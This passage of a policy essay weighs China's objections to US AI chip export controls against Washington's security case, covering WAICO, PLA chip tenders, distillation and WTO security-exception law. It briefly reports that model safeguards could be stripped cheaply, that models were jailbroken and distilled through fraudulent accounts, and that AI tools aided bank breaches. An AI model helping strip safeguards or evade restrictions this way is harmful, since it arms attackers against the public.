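Applied to chips, the prediction would be that restrictions lead to more restrictions. The United States withholds chips to keep China's armed forces behind. China cannot know how far the restrictions will go, so it builds its own chip industry and looks for American dependencies to exploit in return. Washington then has less influence over China and sees reasons to restrict more. Scholars of international relations call this kind of spiral a security dilemma, and the argument is serious whether or not one trusts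 the Chinese government.

The moral rule is harder to apply because American worries about chips in Chinese weapons are security concerns too, and the doctrine offers no way to choose between conflicting concerns. An official in Washington could cite the doctrine against Beijing, since Chinese rearmament also makes other countries feel less safe.

The last part of the argument concerns the costs to everyone else. MOFCOM pointed out in December 2024 that the semiconductor industry is highly globalised and that the American rules disrupt trade between China and third countries, China Daily reported. As a description this is accurate, because under the foreign direct product rule a factory in Taiwan can lose a Chinese customer through a decision made in Washington. He Yadong added that American firms would lose market share in China, and Mao Ning said in 2022 that the controls would harm the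 recovery of the world economy. None of them gave a figure. Their statements show that the controls have costs, which American officials would hardly deny, but not that the costs are too high. (Beijing also says that the controls break world trade law, a separate complaint.)

Xi's concern for developing countries is what he called "new historical injustice in AI", meaning that those which gained least from earlier technologies could lose out again. The chip controls on China explain only a small part of that danger. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) describes more basic shortages in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, one of the region's stronger technology economies, needs 50,000 engineers and produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year. Electricity is also in short supply, and ending the American controls would not provide more engineers or power.

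### The danger of a single dominant country

China made a similar point to Xi's line about a solo performance, more bluntly, in its Global AI Governance Initiative. It announced the Initiative in October 2023, just after the United States had tightened its chip rules, and Global Times presented the two events together. In the Initiative, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It also says all countries should have the right to develop AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system", a phrase that covers one-party states such as China.

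The pairing of monopoly with coercion explains why dominance would matter even if the leading country shared its products generously, since a sole supplier can stop supplying them. In June 2026, a short-lived American order limited Anthropic's newest models to US nationals, according to Wong and colleagues, so it cut off friends of the United States along with its rivals. Washington was specifically worried about the models' hacking abilities, so the order is a poor example of security as a pretext. But it shows what dependence on one country involves, and was probably the best evidence Beijing had for its argument that summer.

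Some supporters argue instead that no country can develop and govern AI alone, however advanced it is, as Luigi Gambardella, head of the Brussels business association ChinaEU, told the Global Times in Shanghai. If that were true, there would be little reason to fear American dominance, because it could not last. Xi avoids this problem because his wording is about what should happen.

China's open-weight models are the most substantial remedy it offers. Once a ministry or a company has downloaded a model's parameters, no government can take them back, so these models directly address the risk of a sudden cut-off. They also perform well. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's, and cost much less to use than the leading American models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Chinese models made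 up 41 per cent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, according to company figures cited in Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). Downloads are a rough measure of use, since many people try a model once and never use it again. Kimi K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even after downloading it, a user needs many powerful chips to run it.

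The other offers are smaller. Xi's 5,000 training places over five years come to about 1,000 a year for all developing countries combined. China will set up centres for applying AI with six groupings: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The weather-warning system that Xi promised to 30 countries already exists, and the Global Times reported customised versions in Nigeria, Djibouti and Pakistan. On the day of the speech, China also published an action plan that includes wider access to computing power, according to CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026). Of these offers, only the wider access to computing power addresses the shortage that the chip controls create.

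### WAICO and Pax Silica

WAICO is meant to be a permanent body for the programme. Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025 that he hoped it would provide AI as a public good through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards (Xi, 2025, *共同开创可持续的美好明天*). When China first proposed the organisation, a foreign ministry official said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

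Chatham House describes all 29 founders as countries of the Global South, including Malaysia, South Africa and Senegal. It uses the label loosely, since the founders also include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai. That brought the total to at least 36. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly with countries from the Global South.

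The United States and its main allies stayed out of WAICO. The JNS opinion article *Does China's world AI coalition change the global order?* calls it isolated compared with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a China-led lender that attracted Western members. Most of the 102 countries and international organisations that sent representatives to the Shanghai conference also left without signing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, but his presence does not commit any UN member. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer noted that earlier Chinese attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful. She thought this offer more attractive than most, but wanted a broader range of countries to sign before she believed in it.

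China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so the American project cannot have been the source of the idea. It may, however, have given Beijing a reason to hurry and a better argument for recruiting members. Several analysts, including George Chen in comments to AP, describe WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, and IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (2026) calls it an apparent response. Schaefer's comparison of WAICO with the Global Partnership on AI, an older body led by Western countries, fits the dates better.

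| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | China proposed it in July 2025; 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026 | The United States launched it in December 2025 |
| Size in summer 2026 | At least 36 signatories | 24 signatories |
| Purpose | Development strategies, governance rules and technical standards | Supply chains for chips, chipmaking equipment, AI and rare earths |
| Members in Southeast Asia | Brunei, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam, at least | The Philippines and Singapore |

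WAICO has more members than Pax Silica, but membership is a poor measure of the two groups' relative weight. IBTimes UK's *US-Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* lists Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands among Pax Silica's first participants. These countries make many of the world's chips and chipmaking machines, so a WAICO member that wants advanced chips will have to deal with companies from Pax Silica countries.

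*AI Diplomacy Divides the World* (Chen, 2026) argues that the two projects have split the world into rival camps and will probably force countries to choose. American policy has moved in that direction. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test" for partners that also worked with China. Wong and colleagues report that by September the United States had drafted a letter telling partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Sending the letter would support Xi's old charge that some countries coerce others into picking sides.

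So far, though, governments have avoided choosing sides. A former Malaysian trade minister said that neutrality includes getting chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. Indonesia, a founding member of China's WAICO, is due to host a data centre with 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027. These cases weaken the talk of rival camps, and Indonesia's access to so many American chips also weakens Beijing's claim that developing countries are harmed by the chip controls.

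### Whose interests openness serves

China would gain from nearly everything it proposes. Its companies want the chips that the United States withholds, and its developers want users abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Beijing uses the 2023 Initiative partly to protect its own access to AI, and the passage on monopolies and coercive measures serves that purpose. Schaefer sees the popularity of China's open models as a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency" on Chinese technology while there are few cheap, open American alternatives. If she is right, countries that adopt Chinese models to depend less on the United States will come to depend somewhat on China.

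Although China calls for respect for every culture in AI, Johanna Costigan said in the same forum that she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on Taiwanese data and in traditional characters. She also thought China's claim to be part of the developing world grows less convincing as its economic power increases.

After The Economist called China's open-source AI a "trap", the Global Times published a Chinese reply. Song Yang, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, said that China was offering the world cheap methods that others can copy, making it easier for poorer countries to start using AI. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told CCTV that Western accounts of direct competition with the United States miss the aim of the speech, which was to create opportunities for all. Both men describe China's good intentions without explaining what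 a country should do if those intentions change.

Beijing's argument can be sound even if Beijing stands to benefit from it, and American officials who want the world to buy American AI have interests of their own. Open weights also limit the harm a supplier can do, because users keep what they have downloaded even if relations with Beijing worsen. Washington has also made the Chinese offer more attractive. Experts quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) said an "erratic" export control strategy, with decisions on access to advanced models made on the fly, had hurt the American effort to sell AI abroad.

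That protection would weaken if users lost access to new releases, because the models they kept would still work but soon fall behind. A BMW representative told the Global Times that new versions of the Chinese models his company uses appear every week. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, three of the country's main developers, whether foreigners should still be able to download their models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House. If Beijing stopped the downloads, WAICO's members would face the same kind of decision from China that Xi had warned them about from the United States.

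## Washington's case that the controls protect national security

American officials say the controls have to cover China's civilian buyers as well as its army because an advanced AI chip has no separate military version. This is their response to Beijing's complaint that Washington restricts ordinary commercial technology.

### Why the controls cover civilian buyers

An AI chip multiplies large grids of numbers, whatever they represent, so a military laboratory can use the same chips and models as a company building a customer service assistant. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite a purchasing notice from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory sought sixteen Nvidia H100s to run two commercial Chinese models, one from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba, for research on electromagnetic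 and infrared modelling, which usually concerns how objects appear to radar and heat sensors.

Washington distrusts promises by civilian Chinese buyers to keep chips away from the army because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which brings civilian and military work together. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from the Georgetown University centre where McFaul and Bresnick work, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It identifies 1,560 winning organisations, 1,222 of which won only one contract. An American exporter trying to avoid military suppliers would need a very long list and would have to keep updating it. But state-owned enterprises and research institutions with longstanding military ties were still the leading winners, so the civilian and military sectors remain partly distinct.

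Open-weight models make end-use promises even less useful, because a buyer can keep its word and still help the Chinese military. A Chinese internet company might use American chips only in its own data centre, as promised, and train a model there and publish the weights. Any PLA unit could then download the model.

Published research and program code cross borders freely, but the United States can withhold advanced chips because they are physical goods from a handful of companies, and the factories that make them depend on American and allied machines. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told the House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese AI laboratories, particularly start-ups, were short of computing power, partly because of the controls and partly because they lacked capital. However, *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission,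 which advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China, notes that chip controls do little about the industrial data Chinese factories accumulate as they use AI.

Each step of the argument is reasonable, but as Beijing objects, the steps together could justify restricting almost any general-purpose product. American officials therefore need evidence that these chips provide a substantial military benefit.

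### Evidence from Chinese purchasing notices

The best public evidence comes from the PLA's own tenders, many of which it publishes. McFaul and Bresnick searched thousands of them. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a report for the business intelligence firm WireScreen, used government as well as military records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts, including those of universities and research institutions.

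| Study | Records | Period | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of PLA documents on AI purchases | 2023–2026 | Hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware |
| Costello | More than 3,800 military and government records | 2019–2025 | A supply network of 374 companies; about 500 requests for advanced chips |
| C4ADS | Chinese procurement contracts | July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | At least 56 restricted US-designed chips bought by universities and research institutions, worth $1.7 million |

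The procurement requests do not prove that the PLA received the chips. Costello's title describes the PLA as "procuring" chips, whereas The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same records as showing what the PLA sought. The Wire China article counts 540 requests for specific models, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 or A800. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* puts the number at about 500 and notes that some notices listed only specifications, which researchers had to match to a chip. The period covered begins three years before the October 2022 controls, so the total includes requests that predate them.

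The contracts that C4ADS found are better evidence that chips changed hands, but they cover only 56 chips, at about $30,000 each, enough to fill seven standard eight-chip servers. That count is a minimum, since buyers often hide restricted processors inside large orders for many products. According to C4ADS, the universities used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies. Such behaviour is why Washington distrusts promises about end use.

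The notices give some idea of what the army wants the chips for. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, lists cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development among the purposes in its summary of the US-China commission's annual report of 18 November 2026. Newtalk also says that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, recently bought H200 chips and rented computing power. McFaul and Bresnick found an earlier example of renting, a July 2024 tender for 10 million core hours of supercomputer time for a PLA unit, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100.

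Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them to build its military. Huang had sales to protect, but some evidence supports his argument. Many of the notices require domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick concede that their data cannot show how widely the PLA uses American chips. The notices show that the Chinese military is interested in American chips, but not that it depends on them.

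The evidence about AI models matters more for a country-wide control. Sixteen chips can run a finished model but are far too few to train a leading one. Limits on sales to a whole country will do little to stop an army from obtaining sixteen chips, but they may slow the civilian laboratories whose models the army uses. In an August 2025 notice, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Two other notices called for DeepSeek, one for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and the other for "psychological attack" and propaganda.

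DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so McFaul and Bresnick infer that slowing labs like it will also hold back the PLA. The inference is sound where the PLA needs the newest models. An older model may be enough for translation or document search, though, and the notices give little indication of how much performance each task requires.

### Cyberattack and frontier models

During 2026, cyberattack became the clearest example of a military capability that comes with general progress in AI. Skill at writing software helps a model find flaws in it, so a developer can hardly improve one skill without improving the other. In March 2025, a PLA unit in Anhui Province had already asked for a cyber range, a practice network for attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

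In a November report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China wrote that an American developer had found in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits unaided. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. The developer rated the model's ability as comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

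The committees added that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, had identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. This finding supports part of the claim, but the institute ranked the model among open-weight ones, so the comparison with Mythos Preview still relies on a claim by an American competitor.

Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the committees estimate that its safeguards could be removed with a few thousand dollars of computing. They cite South Korea as a warning. Several of the largest banks and other financial institutions there were breached within days of each other in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows how useful freely available AI can be to an attacker, but it is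 not evidence that Beijing was involved. A capable American open-weight model would carry the same risk.

The Zhipu case is also awkward for American policy because the company built the model despite being on the Entity List. Supporters of the controls can cite this as a reason to tighten them, and opponents as a sign that they have failed, but the danger is the same either way.

By the time of Xi's speech, neither government was treating AI as a purely commercial matter. They had exchanged what DigiChina calls "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models", including the short-lived American export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Xi himself asked for monitoring and early warning of AI risks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that advanced AI is an ordinary technology that security officials should leave alone.

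### The distillation dispute

A developer distils a model by sending it a very large number of questions and training a second model on the answers, which avoids repeating all the research and computing behind the first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) acknowledges that distillation can be a legitimate training method. The United States complains that Chinese companies distil US models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

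In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, Defense One (2026) reported. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer might also reach. The same month, OpenAI told members of the House committee on China that it had seen evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil leading American models, including by new and disguised methods.

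On 23 April the head of the White House's science and technology office, Michael Kratsios, took up the issue in a memo to federal agencies. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios named no company but accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and of jailbreaking American models, or tricking them past their restrictions. He argued that these campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

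Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded the next day. He called the claims groundless and a smear on China's AI industry, and urged Washington to "stop suppressing China's technological development", PBS reported. Guo also said the Americans had no evidence (Zhou, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*, 2026). Liu Pengyu, a Chinese embassy spokesman, said China attached great importance to protecting intellectual property (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University presented the accusation as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease over China's progress.

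Anthropic had offered some evidence two months earlier, when it named three companies and gave figures, so the claim that there was none goes too far. But Anthropic took those figures from its own records, competes with the companies it accused, and has not given outsiders a way to check how it traced the accounts. The accusation had grown firmer by November, when the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers harvesting American models' outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

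Even if the charge is true, it does not by itself make distillation a matter of national security. Opening false accounts is fraud, and copying a product is a commercial injury. In the week of the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish foreign actors that extract features of American models. Representative Bill Huizenga described such attacks as "economic coercion" and theft of intellectual property, which are terms used in trade disputes.

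The US-China commission offers a better security argument. Its bulletin says that distillation lets Chinese companies bypass safeguards and "effectively circumvent U.S. export controls", since a model's answers give them some of what they would otherwise need chips to produce. Bypassing safeguards matters particularly for hacking. The circumvention argument is only as strong as the case for the chip controls themselves.

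### McGuire on chipmaking tools

Chris McGuire (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 20 November 2025, that controls on chipmaking equipment give the United States more leverage than any other measure in its technology competition with China. Nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied equipment, and China finds that equipment unusually hard to replace with its own. A machine that gets past the controls can produce chips for years, while a single chip adds only a little computing power.

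McGuire judged that the restrictions had slowed Chinese chipmaking but not enough. Key allies, particularly the Netherlands and Japan, had not fully matched the American rules, so advanced Chinese factories could still get essential tools, parts and servicing. To fix this, McGuire proposed country-wide restrictions on all equipment capable of advanced production. McGuire also wants Washington to suspend key allies' exemptions from its extraterritorial controls on such equipment until those allies adopt matching rules.

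This argument is strong on leverage but less complete on security. McGuire also wants the controls to stop China from dominating the manufacture of older "mature-node" chips, such as those in cars and household appliances. Armies need older chips too, so this concern has a security side. But one complaint about the allies is that their looser rules shift market share away from American companies. A policy that extends to ordinary chips and protects American sales comes close to what Beijing means by overstretching national security.

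### The view in Congress that the controls are too loose

Members of both parties in Congress complain that the controls are too weak. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, told the House that limits on physical exports leave China free to "access our tech through the cloud", and the House has passed his bill to extend the controls to remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) also lists Senate proposals that would let Congress review chip licences, have the Commerce Department track chips after export, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

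The licensing figures were these critics' strongest evidence. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records showing that the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million, about four times as many. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

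All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after their licences had cleared. The number of chips that reached China is unclear. Stan (2026) reports in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the third quarter.

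These approvals are harder for Washington to explain than anything in Xi's speech. American officials argue that chips in civilian hands end up helping the PLA, yet the Commerce Department approved hundreds of thousands of them for companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. The administration can reply that its licences come with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, for instance, requires exporters to list remote users in China and certify that end-user rules permit the sale. This gives officials more information than they would have if the chips were smuggled, but it relies on the kind of end-use checks that supporters of country-wide controls consider unreliable.

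Lawmakers have also faulted Nvidia's enforcement. In December 2026, Huang said in a congressional interview that some of the company's chips had ended up in China without its knowledge, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). The next day, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that the company "had no real person in charge" of compliance. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026) reported that Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, compared Nvidia's controls to those of a video game chip maker.

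The president has been less consistent than Congress. In November Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "I understand both sides of it," Trump said. Stable relations with China are also a security interest, and a government may sensibly weigh them against export controls. But a government that readily trades a control for better relations will find it harder to present that control as vital.

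Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) drew a different conclusion from the Nvidia affair, saying that American officials were stretching the definition of national security and using the controversy around Huang as a pretext. As they noted, Washington had wanted tighter controls long before the controversy. But this counts against the idea of a pretext as much as for it, because officials had been giving the same security reasons since 2022.

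### Leadership in AI as a goal

The biggest difficulty for the American side is that its own documents present leadership in AI as an aim, which seems to confirm Xi's objection. In July 2025 Trump released an AI strategy that a news report, archived on News Sniffer as *China calls for global AI cooperation*, described as "aimed at cementing US dominance". Official statements come close to that wording.

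On 15 January 2026 BIS based its new licensing policy on "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". It said the conditions were meant to keep the buyer's country from overtaking "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States" in advanced computing. On that wording, the concern is China's total computing power relative to America's, regardless of who in China uses it.

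In a press release of 15 November 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the United States "the global leader" in the field and commits the country to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology and to preventing uses that threaten national security. The bureau's mission statement includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Congress uses similar language, as in the title of a Senate Banking Committee hearing scheduled for 3 December 2026, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*.

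Supporters of the controls can reply that a lead in a military technology is itself a security interest. A country is safer if it is better than its opponent at finding enemy ships or protecting its own satellites. McFaul and Bresnick warn that the PLA is already experimenting with AI at sea and in space, where it could erode American advantages.

A lead also gives defenders time. If American developers discover a dangerous hacking ability five months before an open-weight Chinese model acquires it, defenders have those months to repair the weaknesses it exploits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that a Council on Foreign Relations expert made a similar argument in December, urging Washington to close gaps in the controls and buy time to upgrade encryption.

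American officials can also cite the House committee on China, which wrote in November that "both governments treat leadership in AI as a national security priority" and that Beijing seeks control of the whole chain of AI technology, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The committee is not a neutral judge of Chinese aims, but the PLA's tenders support the military part of its claim.

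The argument that staying ahead is a legitimate security interest is strongest for abilities with a clear military use, such as hacking or tracking submarines. It is weaker for AI as a whole, where the same lead also brings profits and influence, and it leaves open how large a lead is enough. It also applies equally to China, and the two countries cannot both be ahead. It is therefore a better answer to the charge of overstretching than to Xi's other charge, that some countries place their own security above that of others.

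### American responses to the Shanghai speech

Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department is known to have replied directly to Xi's speech. Xi had not named the United States, and the two governments were preparing for talks on AI, so American officials had little reason to respond.

Six days after Xi complained that countries were overstretching national security, the chip controls came up in Washington in a domestic dispute over whether the administration was neglecting it. On 23 July Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a statutory power to demand records of what she called the administration's "failure to enforce" the controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

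## How to tell a security measure from a trade restriction

Xi objected to "overstretching" national security but did not say how far governments may properly take it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, sets a limit that binds both China and the United States. It forbids members to ban exports or to favour some members' buyers over others'. Article XXI, the security exception, lets a government break these rules to protect its security, but only in certain situations.

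### What Article XXI allows

Paragraph (b) of the article matters most for chips. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or to trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Paragraph (a) also lets members withhold information if they consider its disclosure harmful to those interests.

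Governments disagree about what the words "it considers" apply to. They plainly apply to whether a measure is necessary. If they also apply to the three descriptions, a government could declare an emergency and nobody would be allowed to contradict it, and the drafters would have had little reason to list the descriptions.

The Americans who proposed the wording saw this danger. In July 1947, the US delegate told the negotiators that an exception for anything relating to a member's security interests "would permit anything under the sun", and that countries might use it for measures that "really have a commercial purpose" (reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*). China now makes much the same complaint about the United States.

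During the negotiations, Australia also asked whether a country could block exports of iron ore that would go first to ordinary smelters and only later to another country's military. The American delegate said it could, if the exporting country was satisfied that the purpose of the sale was to supply a military establishment "immediately or ultimately". But when Australia proposed an exception for a country's long-term defence plans, the American delegation objected that this could justify restricting almost anything. Judging by that history, the exception covers restrictions on indirect military supply, but not restrictions based on a general wish to stay ahead.

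In 1949, Czechoslovakia complained about American export licensing, warning that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential". The United States replied that it looked at each application, citing ball bearings declared for farm machinery whose size and precision suggested to its experts that they were for aircraft. GATT members sided with the United States by 17 votes to 1. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, found from the archives that the members went straight to the security exception and never decided whether the licences broke the ordinary rules. The vote therefore shows early sympathy for export controls but gives a modern panel little reasoning to follow.

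### The 2019 test

The WTO's *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first panel report to interpret Article XXI. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking or diverting Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine the matter because only Russia could judge its own security.

The three panellists disagreed, holding that "it considers" does not extend to the three descriptions, so a panel decides for itself whether an emergency exists. They defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough. The government must also have acted during the emergency.

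A government has more freedom in defining its essential security interests, which the panel described as protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. But it must define them in good faith and may not relabel trade interests as security interests. The further the emergency is from war, the more precisely the government has to explain what it is protecting. The measure must also be plausibly connected to that interest. Once a government has met these conditions, it alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

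The panel ruled for Russia because the UN General Assembly had recognised its conflict with Ukraine as armed, and because the restrictions concerned the border between the two countries. It ruled this way even though Russia had described the emergency partly as a "hypothetical" situation.

A government can fail the plausibility test, as Saudi Arabia did in a 2020 ruling. It had cut relations with Qatar, citing terrorism and extremism. The panel accepted that this was an emergency and excused measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible link between fighting terrorism and Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate channel that was copying the broadcaster's programmes.

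The United States has never accepted this approach. In the Russian case it argued that a member's view of its own security is "non-justiciable", meaning that a panel has no legal standards by which to judge it. When WTO members adopted the report, the American representative said the panel had made Russia's arguments for it, a fair criticism given how little Russia had explained. China, a third party in the case, took a middle position. It said the panel could review Russia's claim but should use "extreme caution", and it called for good faith while acknowledging a member's "sole discretion" over its security interests.

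Washington's view has some force, since panellists in Geneva lack intelligence files and no government wants them deciding how it defends itself. But the drafting history counts against this view. The panel found that the American delegation debated in 1947 whether security measures should be open to review, and that those who favoured some review won the vote.

### The metal tariffs

The United States lost under the same test in December 2022. In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the WTO. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* reports that the United States argued that the oversupply of steel amounted to an emergency in international relations. Panels in all four disputes disagreed, according to CSIS's *The WTO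 Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*.

Adam Hodge, spokesman for the Office of the US Trade Representative, rejected the findings the same day. He said the United States had held "for over 70 years" that WTO dispute settlement cannot review issues of national security (USTR 2022). China welcomed the ruling and argued that the national security exception is no "safe harbour" for protectionism (quoted in Kanth 2022).

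The tariffs stayed in place, and the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because Washington had been blocking appointments. As the law firm Wiley explained in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, this put the disputes on hold indefinitely. Any country that loses a case can now avoid the ruling in the same way, unless it has agreed to another form of appeal.

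The metals rulings hurt the American position on chips less than they might appear to. The metals tariffs protected an industry from a glut, and they also hit Norway and Turkey, which are military allies of the United States. The chip controls restrict a rival's access to a technology with military uses, and they cost American companies sales. The principle that a panel may review a security claim still carries over from the metals cases.

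### China's complaint against the chip controls

China filed its own case, DS615, on 12 December 2022, three days after the metals reports came out. Kanth reported that China accused the US of over-generalising the concept of national security, so the complaint Xi repeated in Shanghai has been before the WTO for four years.

China relies mainly on two of the GATT's ordinary rules. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports except through duties and similar charges, and refusing a licence is a forbidden restriction. Article I requires most-favoured-nation treatment, which means that if a member gives an advantage, such as easier export formalities, to goods bound for one country, it must give the same advantage to like goods bound for every other member. China argues that the US applies a presumption of denial to a chip if the buyer is Chinese, but much easier terms to the same chip if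 the buyer is from most other countries.

China also says in the filing that the US controls "arbitrarily over-stretch the normal scope of export controls". It counts about 2,800 items on the US control list, compared with roughly 1,800 under international arrangements, and says traders may need as many as 29 steps to work out their obligations. To argue that the real aim is economic, China quotes the Export Control Reform Act, in which Congress made it US policy to maintain leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing.

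In January 2024, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the controls had forced Nvidia to withdraw the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, from the Chinese market, as reported in Xinhua's *US export control slammed to curb China's chip industry* (2024). The card performs about 330 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its total processing performance (TPP) is roughly 330 × 16 = 5,280, just over the threshold of 4,800. The example supports Beijing's case because a performance limit restricts a powerful chip regardless of what its buyer wants it for. Washington can answer that someone could put many such cards in a data centre, but that argument depends on what a buyer might do.

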